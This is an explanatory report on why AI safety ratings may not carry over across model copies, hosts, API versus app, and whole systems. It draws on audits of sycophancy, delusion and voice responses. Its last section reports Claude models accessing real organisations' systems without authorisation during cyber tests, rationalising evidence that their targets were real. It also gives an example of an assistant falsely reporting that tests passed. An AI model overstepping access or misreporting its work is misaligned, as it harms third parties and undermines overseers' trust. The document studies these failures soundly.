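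A tester can also work from the text of the replies alone. *API-TAIL* (2026) tests for an excess of replies that would be unusual for the advertised model, after allowing for the different ways honest hosts run it. On 26 honest services, its false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When a different model answered a tenth of requests, the test detected the switch at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. This accuracy is useful but not enough to support an accusation, because if an auditor checked all 26 honest services once, a false-alarm rate of 6.9% would produce nearly two false alarms on average.

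These tests check a model's identity, so they can show only that a rating is about the right model. A host that fails might be running something safer, and one that passes a tolerant test like API-TAIL might still use different settings from those used in the safety test.

### When one name covers several models

Sometimes the developer causes confusion about which version of a model was rated. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised the model's second place on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The ranked model was an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation and did not release. Meta disclosed the tuning in a note to its announcement, but LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer. The downloadable version ranked around 32nd when LMArena added it.

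The version of Llama 4 Maverick scored on LMArena had been further trained to please voters, and readers could not tell from the name which version had earned the score. LMArena measures which answers people like, so this was not a safety failure, but a safety leaderboard could easily have the same problem. A rating should therefore identify the exact file, for instance by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if any part of the file does.

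Names also cause problems when people keep using old versions. In the sample from Li and colleagues, the older DeepSeek-V3 and R1 models together received 32% of requests for the model families shown, while the newer DeepSeek-V3.2 received about 25%. Qwen2.5-72B also remained in use after Alibaba had released newer Qwen models. The data don't show why, but a firm that has thoroughly tested its app with one version has a reason not to switch.

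Ratings that cover only the latest flagship model give these users no current results. A rater could keep old results online under exact version names and retest popular old models when new kinds of jailbreak appear. Attackers keep learning, so a good jailbreak score from two years ago may overstate how well a model resists attacks now.

### When to discard a rating

A safety rating should not carry over to a model that has been trained further, even on data that look harmless, or to a new release or different variant under the same name. These are new models, so testers need to repeat the old questions and add ones that suit the new purpose. A model retrained for medical use might refuse every request in the original test and still give dangerous advice about doses.

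Quantization and hosting call for more judgement. They are supposed to preserve the model's behaviour, so the original provides a natural baseline:

| Change | What to do with the existing rating |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, or removal of safeguards | Discard it |
| New release, or another variant with the same name | Discard it |
| Copy at 4 bits or fewer | Suspend it until someone compares that exact file with the original |
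| Copy at 8 bits | Keep it, with a spot check |
| Different serving software | Match the settings, then do a spot check |
| Different host | Check the model's identity, then do a spot check |
| Different batch size | Keep it, unless very rare failures matter |

A spot check should put the same prompts to the original model and the copy and compare their rates of unsafe answers, because changes in individual answers are weak evidence that safety has changed. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that 6.7–12.0% of harmful prompts got highly inconsistent responses from the same weights when only the random seed and the amount of randomness changed. In one test, Kaya's 8-bit copies got a different verdict from the originals on 3–10% of prompts, but the changes in each direction roughly cancelled out.

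The number of prompts a spot check needs also depends on the share of verdicts that change between the original and the copy. If that share is c and the tester uses n prompts, the standard error of the difference in rates is roughly √(c/n) when the true difference is small. With 10% of verdicts changing, 100 prompts give a margin of error of about 6 percentage points and 400 prompts give about 3. A hundred prompts would probably reveal the losses that Kadadekar found in AWQ and GPTQ copies, but could easily miss a loss of 4 points. If the spot check finds a clear loss, the old rating no longer applies and the copy needs a full test.

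The tutoring firm fine-tuned its model, so a rating of the developer's original weights no longer covers it, and the firm should test its own version in full. If the host later converts that version to 8 bits, a few hundred prompts should be enough to test the new copy, but the host should compare it with the firm's fine-tuned version, not the developer's original.

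## Why a tested model and the product built on it behave differently

Even after the tutoring firm has tested its own weights, it doesn't know how the finished app will behave. Testers usually send their questions through an API, which is cheap and easy to automate, whereas most people use a chatbot through an app or a website. A result from one setting may not hold in the other (a failure of context validity), even when the questions are realistic and the model is the right one.

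### What surrounds the model in an app

When a user sends a message in a chatbot app, the company's software first selects which model will answer, a step called routing. The choice can depend on the user's subscription, the message itself or an experiment the company is running. In 2025 OpenAI said it might move sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk et al., 2026) found no indication of this rerouting in API calls to GPT-4o.

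The software then adds text that the user doesn't see, including the company's system prompt and perhaps the user's saved preferences and details from earlier chats. If the model searches the web, its answer depends partly on the pages it finds. The company also chooses how much randomness and reasoning to allow, and a filter can block the answer before it reaches the screen.

Some voice modes add further steps by turning speech into text and the reply back into speech, while in others a single model processes the sound directly. Spoken replies also tend to be shorter, because listeners can't skim.

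A plain API request includes no hidden app instructions, memory or search unless the customer adds them. It may still pass through a filter, and filtering produced the perfect refusal scores for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in *AIR-BENCH Live*.

Any of these layers can make the product safer or less safe than the API. The evidence on memory is particularly thin. In *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026) asked 15 volunteers to answer psychological questionnaires and then put the same questions to their regular chatbots, in apps with memory. The researchers report correlations between the chatbots' answers and their users', but call this part of their work a pilot.

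### Seven chatbots tested both ways

The most careful comparison is *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), from Stanford University. Between March and May 2026, the researchers tested seven systems from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, putting the same questions from nine benchmarks to each app and to the closest matching API model. Six of the benchmarks cover general abilities such as school mathematics, and the researchers used a shortened set of 858 questions for these. The other three cover social bias, specialist knowledge and sycophancy.

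The researchers ran every question five times on each surface. Their software submitted the question to all the sessions within seconds, so a model update between the two tests is unlikely to explain any difference. Each question started a new chat, with memory and personalisation turned off. The researchers also turned off search and other tools in ChatGPT and Claude. Gemini had no switch for search, so they added a request not to use it, in the app and through the API.

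All seven systems scored lower in the app than through the API, by an average of 3.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 5.6). They were also less consistent in the app, where two runs of the same question were both right or both wrong 94.8% of the time, compared with 96.9% through the API.

Sycophancy had by far the largest average gap, at about 12 points. The test uses posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Each of its 100 pairs contains an original post whose author other users judged to be in the right, and a version rewritten so that the author is in the wrong. A model fails a pair if it sides with the author both times. The last two columns below give the percentage of pairs that each system passed.

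| System | Average API lead, all nine tests | Sycophancy test, API | Sycophancy test, app |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 2.4 | 67.6 | 70.6 |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 4.6 | 84.8 | 75.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.7 | 72.6 | 44.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6 | 77.0 | 66.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.4 | 79.2 | 68.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 4.3 | 85.8 | 66.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | 1.9 | 86.6 | 78.8 |

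Claude Haiku 4.5 had the audit's largest gap between the API and the app, 28.4 points on the sycophancy test. It sided with both authors in 27% of pairs through the API and in 56% in the app. The next largest gaps were 19.0 points each, for Gemini 3 Flash Fast on the same test and for GPT 5.4 Thinking on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out who or what a sentence refers to. On the eight tests other than sycophancy, the average gap was a little over 2 points.

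GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 Instant differed by an average of 4.5 points, in either direction, when both ran through the API. GPT 5.4 Thinking differed from its own app by about the same amount.

Rankings also differed between the API and the apps. On the sycophancy test, GPT 5.3 Instant ranked last of the seven through the API but third in the apps. On the bias test, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8 to 91.5) but lower in the app (90.8 to 93.9), so a buyer who chose between them on the API result would have picked the one that did worse in the product.

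Across the nine benchmarks, the rank correlation between API and app scores averaged 0.52. That average probably understates how useful API rankings are. The correlation was 0.07 for school mathematics and 0.11 for general knowledge, where all seven systems scored within a few points of one another and tiny changes could reorder them. It was 0.96 for specialist knowledge, where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%. When each system's nine scores are averaged first, the correlation between the API and app rankings is above 0.9. But people who want a safety rating usually care about a particular behaviour, and the correlations for sycophancy and social bias were 0.50 and 0.46.

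### Imitating the app through the API

If the app's hidden settings caused the gap, copying them into API requests might close it. Wang and colleagues tried this for five of the systems, using versions of their system prompts circulated online. The API's answers became about as inconsistent as the app's, but the accuracy gap remained. They report an average gap, ignoring direction, of 6.5 points without the prompts and 6.4 with them. Averaging the individual results they published gives smaller gaps, 3.8 and 4.2 points, but also shows no improvement.

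The system prompts did affect scores, sometimes a lot. When the researchers added Gemini 3 Flash Fast's prompt, its sycophancy score fell from 85.8 to 55.9, well below the app's 66.8. Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 79.2 to 88.0, further from its app's 68.1. Across the nine tests, the prompt brought Gemini 3 Flash Fast closer to its app and took GPT 5.3 Instant further away. The prompts may not have matched the apps' behavior more closely because the circulated versions were incomplete or out of date, or because other parts of the apps offset their effects.

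Changing the amount of randomness made no significant difference in any of eight comparisons, and changing the amount of reasoning made a significant difference in only one of eight. These experiments covered four models and two tests, one on social bias and one on completing everyday scenarios. They did not include the sycophancy test or WinoGrande, so the randomness or reasoning setting could still explain the largest gaps.

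### What web search changes

The Stanford team kept search off where they could, but many people use chatbots with it on. At the University of Pennsylvania, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, tested GPT-5.3 Instant both ways. They put 401 questions to the ChatGPT website, without logging in, and to the API, running each question three times in each condition. These are the percentages of correct answers:

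| Benchmark | API, no search | App, no search | API, search | App, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ (social bias) | 81.9 | 79.1 | 77.8 | 75.9 |
| SafetyBench | 88.5 | 85.9 | 80.6 | 84.4 |

Search made both versions less accurate. On SafetyBench it lowered the API's score by almost 8 points and the app's by 1.5, which moved the app from behind the API to ahead of it. The study doesn't establish why. The two versions also cited mostly different sources. For a given question, only 4% of the web pages that either version cited were cited by both, which matters if the product is meant to direct people to reliable health or legal information.

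On BBQ, GPT-5.3 Instant scored about 2.5 points higher in the app than through the API in the Stanford audit, but 2.8 points lower in the Pennsylvania audit. The Pennsylvania difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Both teams requested the same model name through the API, but they chose different questions, and the Stanford team used ChatGPT Enterprise accounts while the Pennsylvania team stayed logged out. Either difference could explain the conflicting results. If the accounts are responsible, a single rating for "the ChatGPT app" would be too broad, because the app's behavior would depend on how users access it.

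### Long conversations about delusions

Multiple-choice tests are a poor measure of how a chatbot responds to someone who is becoming delusional, which news reports and several lawsuits have made a prominent concern. Kirgis and colleagues at Princeton University studied such responses in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. They tried each of 14 opening messages, on subjects such as vaccine conspiracies and signs of mania, with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, both in the app and through the API. Another model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user. For the app conversations, research assistants copied its messages into ChatGPT by hand.

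Two assistants graded each reply for four protective behaviours, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help, and four harmful ones, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true. They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3. The table shows the average total per reply.

| Behaviour | ChatGPT-4o, API | ChatGPT-4o, app | ChatGPT-5, API | ChatGPT-5, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
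| Protective | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |

ChatGPT-4o behaved much worse through the API, while ChatGPT-5 behaved somewhat better. The ChatGPT-4o result is fairly solid, but the ChatGPT-5 result is weaker because the difference in harmful behaviour is well within the margin of error and the difference in protective behaviour is only suggestive.

The API results also overstated how much OpenAI's newer model had improved for users. Between ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, harmful behaviour fell by 85% through the API and by 69% in the app. Protective behaviour rose about seventeenfold through the API but only by about a third in the app.

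The length of the test also matters. Early in the conversations, ChatGPT-4o reinforced delusions and escalated much more through the API than in the app, but this difference had disappeared after about 15 turns. A five-turn test would therefore have made the app look far safer than it was in longer conversations. Even 20 turns is short compared with some real conversations, and the researchers used temporary chats, so they couldn't measure the effect of memory.

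### Asking for help by voice

Whether a person types or speaks to an app can also affect the response. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Not the Same Protector*, wrote a short account of a fight over a bottle of perfume that ends with the speaker falling down the stairs and hitting their head. They gave it to four models 30 times each by API, as text in the app and by voice in the app. They counted how many replies told the user to seek medical care and how many asked whether the user was safe or hurt.

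| Model | Advised medical care: API | App, text | App, voice | Asked about safety: API | App, text | App, voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 30 | 30 | 25 | 0 | 23 | 22 |
| Gemini | 30 | 30 | 25 | 0 | 28 | 8 |
| GPT | 30 | 30 | 21 | 0 | 4 | 15 |
| Grok | 30 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Every model gave the medical advice in all its API and text replies, but Grok gave it in only 10 of 30 voice replies. This is a serious omission because UK clinical guidance says anyone with concerns after a head injury should be encouraged to get medical advice immediately. An injured person may also be more likely to speak than to type.

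Voice replies may leave out the advice because they are short. Grok's typical voice reply had 42 words, compared with 388 for text. Lee and colleagues argue that length can't be the whole explanation, because GPT gave the advice less often by voice even though its typical voice and text replies were about equally long (113 and 118 words). But GPT's voice replies that left out the advice typically had only 26 words, while those that included it typically had 140, so length may well have played a part. Short replies can still include the advice, as all 30 of Gemini's API replies did in about 45 words.

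The comparison between API and app is weaker than the one between voice and text, because the API and app tests often used different models. The researchers tested Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite through the API and Gemini 3.5 Flash in the app. Claude's API didn't accept audio, so Claude got a transcript and measurements of the speaker's voice. The GPT app results came from ChatGPT's "Work" interface, which is designed for tasks. None of the 120 API replies asked about safety, but this may have more to do with the choice of models than with the API. Even so, a firm that builds an app on one of these API models shouldn't expect it to ask an injured pupil about their safety just because the consumer chatbot does. The study also used only one story, so the exact rates may not hold for other emergencies.

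### One model name, two opposite scores

*Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina, 2026) asked models to rate the scientific reliability of a statement from 0 to 100. The statement comes from an ethnonationalist theory that evolutionary biologists reject. It begins with accepted ideas about evolution, then claims that migration and mixing weaken the evolutionary benefits of group cohesion. In February 2026, Grok 4.1 Fast gave the statement an average rating of 75.0 through the API and 5.5 on the web.

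Thirteen of the web version's fifteen answers were a bare 0, and the other two were 40 and 42. In one answer the model wrote 40 and then added a 0. These scores made the web version look much better at spotting pseudo-science, but Scarso and colleagues interpret the zeros as a breakdown rather than a judgement, noting that two other versions of Grok on the web never gave a zero.

An instruction to reject this kind of claim might also have produced mostly zeros. The web version could still rate claims, since all the models, on both surfaces, gave high scores to a true statement about natural selection. An outsider can't tell which explanation is right, but the difference matters because a deliberate rule would probably last longer than a fault.

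Three months earlier, the two versions had been close, at 74.8 through the API and 71.7 on the web. Anyone who compared them in November and judged the API a good substitute for the website would have been badly wrong by February.

The API version didn't always rate the statement as more credible. Gemini 3 Pro scored it 15.0 through the API and 35.7 on the web. Claude Opus 4.1 refused to rate it in all 15 web runs but gave it 25 every time through the API. The researchers set the API's randomness to zero, which they couldn't do on the web. That could explain some of the extra variation in web scores, but it is unlikely to explain a gap of almost 70 points.

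They also stopped using OpenRouter, an intermediary that passes requests to many models, after its results differed from those of the developers' own APIs by up to 10 points. The Princeton team had used OpenRouter for their API tests, so some of the gap they found could come from OpenRouter, although the effect would have to be large to explain the ChatGPT-4o results.

### Silent updates

A product can change after a test without any announcement. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as an undisclosed change to a deployed system that materially affects its behaviour for users. The change might be to the weights, to a surrounding part such as the system prompt or filter, or to how the app differs from the API.

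Grok is a likely example. In late October 2025, Grok 4's web ratings of the pseudo-scientific statement ranged from 10 to 92. About two weeks later they had settled at 70 to 75, while the API's average remained 24.8. This suggests that xAI changed something around the model, or switched the model on the website alone. Elon Musk had reposted a message about an update to Grok's system prompts, but Scarso and colleagues found no official documentation of it.

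ChatGPT-5 also changed through the API. In August 2025, an earlier project ran the same 14 opening messages on the gpt-5-chat-latest endpoint, and harmful behaviours outweighed protective ones by about ten to one. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test in early October, protective behaviours clearly outweighed harmful ones. The results for ChatGPT-4o were about the same both times, so a change in the testing method probably didn't cause the difference.

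OpenAI says this endpoint points to whichever version of GPT-5 ChatGPT currently uses, so the name was always meant to cover more than one version. Such names are common. DeepSeek, for example, kept the name deepseek-chat through several versions of its model. Keeping the name saves customers from rewriting their software, but a rating that gives only the name may describe a version that is no longer available.

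Researchers can sometimes detect these changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 API endpoints from ten providers over more than four months. The researchers recorded the probabilities that a model assigned to possible next words, which can shift before its answers look any different. They found 37 suspected changes at seven providers, 34 of them involving open-weight models, whose users might expect stability. When they asked about some earlier suspected changes, the hosts Lambda and Nebius AI wouldn't give details, though Nebius said it made changes regularly.

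An alarm from a tool that detects changes in an LLM API doesn't show what changed or whether it affected safety. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), which covers detecting changes from replies alone, lists fine-tuning, quantization, distillation, a new system prompt and further reinforcement learning as possible causes. A safety rater would still have to repeat the safety tests.

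### Whether the app and the API use the same weights

Outsiders can't confirm that an app and an API use the same checkpoint, which weakens all these comparisons of the two. Wang and colleagues matched each app to the API model with the closest name and call this a central limitation. The Princeton team had better grounds for assuming a match, because OpenAI offers the two endpoints they used as equivalents of its chat models, but they still had to rely on the company's claim.

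Abraham and Bucknall examined nine developers that sell access to their models and found that none gave outsiders a way to trace an API reply to the safety evaluation of the exact version that produced it. This was true even though seven published numerical safety results, all nine offered dated or versioned model names, and five documented how customers could stay on one version.

This limits what the studies can show about causes. Let S(A, a) be the API's score, from weights A and surrounding layers *a*, and let S(B, b) be the app's score, from weights B and layers *b*. The gap between them splits into two parts:

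S(A, a) − S(B, b) = [S(A, a) − S(B, a)] + [S(B, a) − S(B, b)]

The difference between a tested model's sycophancy score and the app's score combines the effect of different weights with the effect of different layers, such as the system prompt and filters. Outsiders can measure only the total. If the app scores 3 points worse, the layers might account for the whole gap, or the app could have weights that are 7 points better and layers that make it 10 points worse. This evidence therefore doesn't show that ChatGPT's or Claude's app makes the underlying model more sycophantic.

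Someone choosing a product doesn't need to know why its score differs from the API score. They need the product's score, S(B, b), and if they use the API score, S(A, a), instead, their error is the whole difference between the two. If the weights turn out to differ, there is more reason not to rely on the API score, because the test was of another model.

There is no simple correction either. Subtracting 3.4 points from every API score would have worsened the estimate for GPT 5.3 Instant on the bias test, where its app did better than the API. A very large difference between two models on an API test will probably persist in their apps, as it did for specialist knowledge, but a difference of a few points is poor evidence about which app to choose. API tests are also appropriate for a customer who will use the API in the same way, or for a regulator worried about what criminals could do with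 it.

Developers could separate the two effects by running one checkpoint and adding the app's layers one at a time. Outsiders who try to study the apps face technical obstacles, and terms of service may also forbid automated use of a chat website. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers had terms that restrict benchmarking or could discourage it.

The tutoring firm can find the cause of a difference more easily than any of these auditors, because it knows which weights it fine-tuned, wrote the system prompt and built the scaffold. If its app gives worse answers than the weights did in testing, the firm can remove the parts it added one by one to see whether the problem disappears. If it doesn't, the firm can run the same questions on its own copy of the weights and compare the answers with the host's.

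## Safety as a property of whole systems

The tutoring firm can find the part of the app that makes its answers worse and still not know whether a bad answer hurts a pupil, because that also depends on things outside the app, such as whether a teacher notices. Some researchers go further and argue that it rarely makes sense to call a model safe or unsafe.

### The email and the false report

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argued in *AI safety is not a model property* (March 2024) that, with a few exceptions, a question about AI safety is meaningful only if it specifies a context.

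Suppose someone asks a model for a friendly message telling a colleague that a deadline has moved and the new schedule is attached. The same wording could be used in an ordinary office email with a real schedule attached or in a phishing email with a malicious attachment. The model doesn't see the attachment, so it would have to refuse to write any emails at all to be sure of never writing a phishing email.

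Narayanan and Kapoor find the same problem elsewhere. A model can't distinguish a homework essay question from the same question asked for another reason. Most of the questions a bioterrorist would need to ask are about ordinary laboratory work. Even a model that produced only true sentences could help with disinformation, because a propagandist can ask for accurate summaries and add the misleading context afterwards. They therefore want most defences against misuse placed where attackers use the output, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses for phishing. A company that hosts a model can also review hundreds of requests from one account, which reveal much more about the user's purpose than any single request.

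They allow some exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. At first they also listed intimate images made without the subject's consent, but they withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model has no way to check who has consented. They still think it reasonable for a developer to make its model refuse all nude images, since the public would lose much less than if the model refused to help with email. So building a refusal into a model can be worthwhile even when the model lacks the context to judge each request, provided that people lose little when it refuses harmless ones.

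The legal researcher Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, agrees with several of Narayanan and Kapoor's points but objects to their blanket rule. He argues that some protections belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the context of use, and that deciding which takes careful judgement. The two positions are closer than their titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor also say that training models to behave well is useful. They mostly ask what determines whether harm occurs, while O'Keefe asks where to put protections.

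Narayanan and Kapoor seem to be right about the email. Even when the model's job is to catch phishing, its surroundings matter a great deal. Litvak (2026), in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, tested 11 models as automatic email assistants with 10 kinds of system prompt. The amount of phishing that got through depended strongly on the combination of model and prompt. One model let through less than 1% in its best configuration, but a company couldn't infer much from that figure about the same model under a different prompt.

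A model that deceives its user is a different case, because the model has information that the user lacks. For example, a coding assistant might report that a program passed all its tests when it never ran them. Training the model to report its work accurately would help in every product built on it, whereas an outside filter would have to check each claim separately. This case supports O'Keefe's view. Narayanan and Kapoor could largely accept it, because their essay is mainly about misuse and they say their argument applies less strongly to other failures.

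Context still affects how much harm the false report does. The user loses a few minutes if the firm's software reruns the tests automatically, but a broken program might reach customers if nobody checks. The model's honesty and the firm's checking are both worth having, and developers combine the two. For long tasks, OpenAI trained its model to keep remembering its instructions and built a monitor that reviews the whole session and can pause it for the user to inspect.

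### Starting from what could go wrong

Engineers faced a similar problem long before language models. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, trace modern safety engineering to about 1950, when it developed in response to the risks of space flight and some military technology. Safety engineers first identify hazards, which are situations that could lead to harm, such as a syringe pump delivering a drug at the wrong rate. They then work backwards from each hazard to the combinations of faults that could cause it (fault tree analysis), or forwards from each part's possible faults to their effects on the system (failure modes and effects analysis). They aim for a design in which no single failure creates a hazard.

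A hazard can also arise when no part has failed. In the tutoring app, one hazard is that a pupil writes about self-harm and no adult finds out. Suppose the filter deletes such messages before they reach the software that alerts the school. The school would get no alert, yet each part would pass its own test, because the filter blocks what it should and the alert software works whenever it receives a message.

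For this reason, engineers call safety an emergent property, one that comes from interactions among parts, people and organisations. Most measurement leaves out those interactions. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) catalogues 791 measures of whether AI systems follow ethical principles. It found that 57.3% assessed the model, 42.6% its output, and 25.4% how users and outputs interact (some measures fell into more than one category). Nearly half concerned fairness, and the collection ended in early 2024, so these figures don't describe today's safety tests. But they suggest that researchers tend to measure the parts that are easiest to access.

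The argument in a safety case draws on this analysis and applies only to a particular use in a defined environment. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home, it must limit its force because it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably. In a factory, the people most at risk are probably maintenance staff, and the main protection may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work. A safety case for the care home would leave out that protection, even though the robot is the same.

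They call this kind of work "downstream" safety, and contrast it with the "upstream" safety work that AI developers do on general models:

| | Upstream | Downstream |
|---|---|---|
| What people assess | A general model | A system in a defined use |
| Where they start | What the model can do | What could hurt someone |
| Harms considered | Many, including weapons, cyberattacks and political manipulation | Traditionally physical injury, and sometimes environmental damage |
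| Typical evidence | Capability tests and attempts to provoke bad behaviour | Analysis of how faults cause hazards, with access to the design |
| Pace of change | Rapid, and users can adapt the model | Slower, with most scrutiny before deployment |

Google DeepMind's framework sets "critical capability levels", which are thresholds at which a model may pose greater risk without further safeguards. One of these levels covers a model's ability to acquire resources and run more copies of itself. Judged by its downstream effects, this ability isn't yet a hazard, because the copies might be doing something harmless, such as searching for signs of cancer or drawing pictures.

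But downstream analysis needs a defined use, and a general model doesn't have one. Its developer can't list everything that customers, criminals or thieves might do with it, so testing for dangerous abilities is a reasonable first step. The results can also guide downstream analysis. If tests show that a model gives in too easily when users disagree, the tutoring firm should consider what happens when a pupil insists that a wrong answer is right.

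The most ambitious upstream argument is "inability", the claim that a model couldn't cause an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting. If that were true, one assessment of the weights would cover that kind of harm in every app. The claim is hard to defend for a very capable model because it has to hold for scaffolds and tools the testers haven't tried.

### Two filters that each miss one in a hundred

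Safety engineers are also wary of combining the ratings of separate parts. Suppose filters A and B each miss 1 harmful request in 100, and a request does harm only if it gets past both. It is tempting to multiply the two rates and conclude that 1 request in 10,000 gets through. The correct calculation is:

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A has missed)

If the failures are independent, the last term is still 1 in 100 and the simple multiplication is right. If B misses every request that A misses, the last term is 1 and adding B does not reduce the number of missed requests.

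| Share of A's misses that B also misses | Requests that get past both | Out of a million harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0 |
| 1% (independent failures) | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 200 | 5,000 |
| All | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |

Every row is consistent with the same two ratings. A buyer who knows only that each filter misses 1% can't tell whether the pair will let through 10,000 requests in a million or none.

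Filters probably seldom fail independently, because some requests are harder to recognise than others. Suppose 98% of requests are crude and 2% are subtle. Both filters catch every crude request, and each misses a random half of the subtle ones. Each filter then misses 1 in 100 requests overall. A quarter of the subtle requests get past both filters, which is 1 in 200 of all requests. That is 50 times the 1 in 10,000 that multiplying the two miss rates would give, even though neither filter's mistakes affect the other's.

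Engineers look for two kinds of shared failure. In a common mode failure, several systems fail in the same way at the same time, perhaps because they use the same software. In a common cause failure, one event, such as a flood, disables several systems at about the same time. McDermid and colleagues suggest using these ideas to judge the safeguards around AI models. Two filters built on the same language model would be an obvious concern. Buying both filters from one company might also be a concern, because models from one developer often make the same mistakes.

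A tester can measure the overlap by collecting requests that got past A and trying B on them. Out of 300 such requests, B should miss about 3 if the failures are independent and about 150 if B shares half of A's blind spots. The result describes only the requests in the test, and an attacker who finds a wording that gets past both filters can use it repeatedly.

### One model, 30 points apart

A scaffold can change what a model can do as well as what its safeguards catch. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard setup and 100% in one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, November 2026).

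ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) has more detail on the previous model. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. These are the scores at each level of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
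|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Changing the reasoning effort level moves the score by as much as 45 points in the standard setup, but by about 3 in the adapted setup. Someone who had used only one setup would therefore misjudge both how much reasoning effort matters and how good the model is.

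An earlier model showed the same pattern. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a six-level game in which no frontier model on the public leaderboard had solved more than the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when its reasoning was preserved and its long conversations were condensed.

ARC Prize now publishes both scores because the standard setup compares models on equal terms, while the adapted one shows how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra in a third setup, where the model could run its own code and built a set of tools for each game. ARC Prize describes those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

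The puzzles test ability, so a 30-point gap on them doesn't imply a 30-point gap in how often a model refuses harmful requests. The choice of scaffold matters most in tests of dangerous abilities. A regulator checking whether a model could carry out a cyberattack should want it tested with the best scaffold an attacker might plausibly build, since a poor one could make a dangerous model look harmless. A school buying an app would learn more from a test that uses the app's own scaffold.

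### When the tests reached real computers

A system can keep a model safe by restricting what it can do, but only while the restriction holds. *AI Safety Is a Category Error* (2026) imagines an app that can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog". However intelligent the model inside is, the app can only classify pictures of food.

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests required the models to find a hidden piece of information in a fictional company's systems. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left them connected. Anthropic had switched off its usual safeguards against hacking to measure what the models could do.

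In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributed the three incidents known at the time more to the test setup and its operation than to the models' alignment. Anthropic revised that view in September with *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It still considered the misconfiguration the immediate cause, but also judged the models' conduct misaligned because they had explained away evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued the task recklessly.

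Anthropic reached this judgement partly by replaying the incidents with changes. When researchers made it clearer to Claude Mythos 5 that it wasn't in a simulation, the model acknowledged possible real-world harm more often but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had described its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise. In replays, it acted against the target about 69% of the time. That fell to about 23% when researchers added a notice that access was not permitted, and to zero when they added a more forceful note to its instructions. The weights were the same throughout, so the drop came from a few words in the model's surroundings.

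The choice of weights also made a large difference. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for its successor Mythos 5.1, 31% for Opus 5 and 12% for Sonnet 5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a similar contrast on a different test, in which GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did.

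Anthropic's rates are probably higher than an ordinary environment would produce, because an AI auditor was trying to provoke the models. The models were also right when they stated that the scenario was a simulation. Bengio and colleagues warn that safety testing has become less reliable as models get better at telling tests from real use. In the actual incidents involving Mythos 5 and an internal research model, however, the models mistakenly treated the real internet as a test.

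A fault tree would connect the two causes, the open connection and the models' recklessness, with an AND gate, meaning that the harm required both. Anthropic believes that properly isolating the tests would have prevented all four incidents. If the models had stopped at the first good evidence that a target was real, they would have prevented most of the damage, even with the connection open. Assessing only the weights or only the test environment would have missed one of the two causes.

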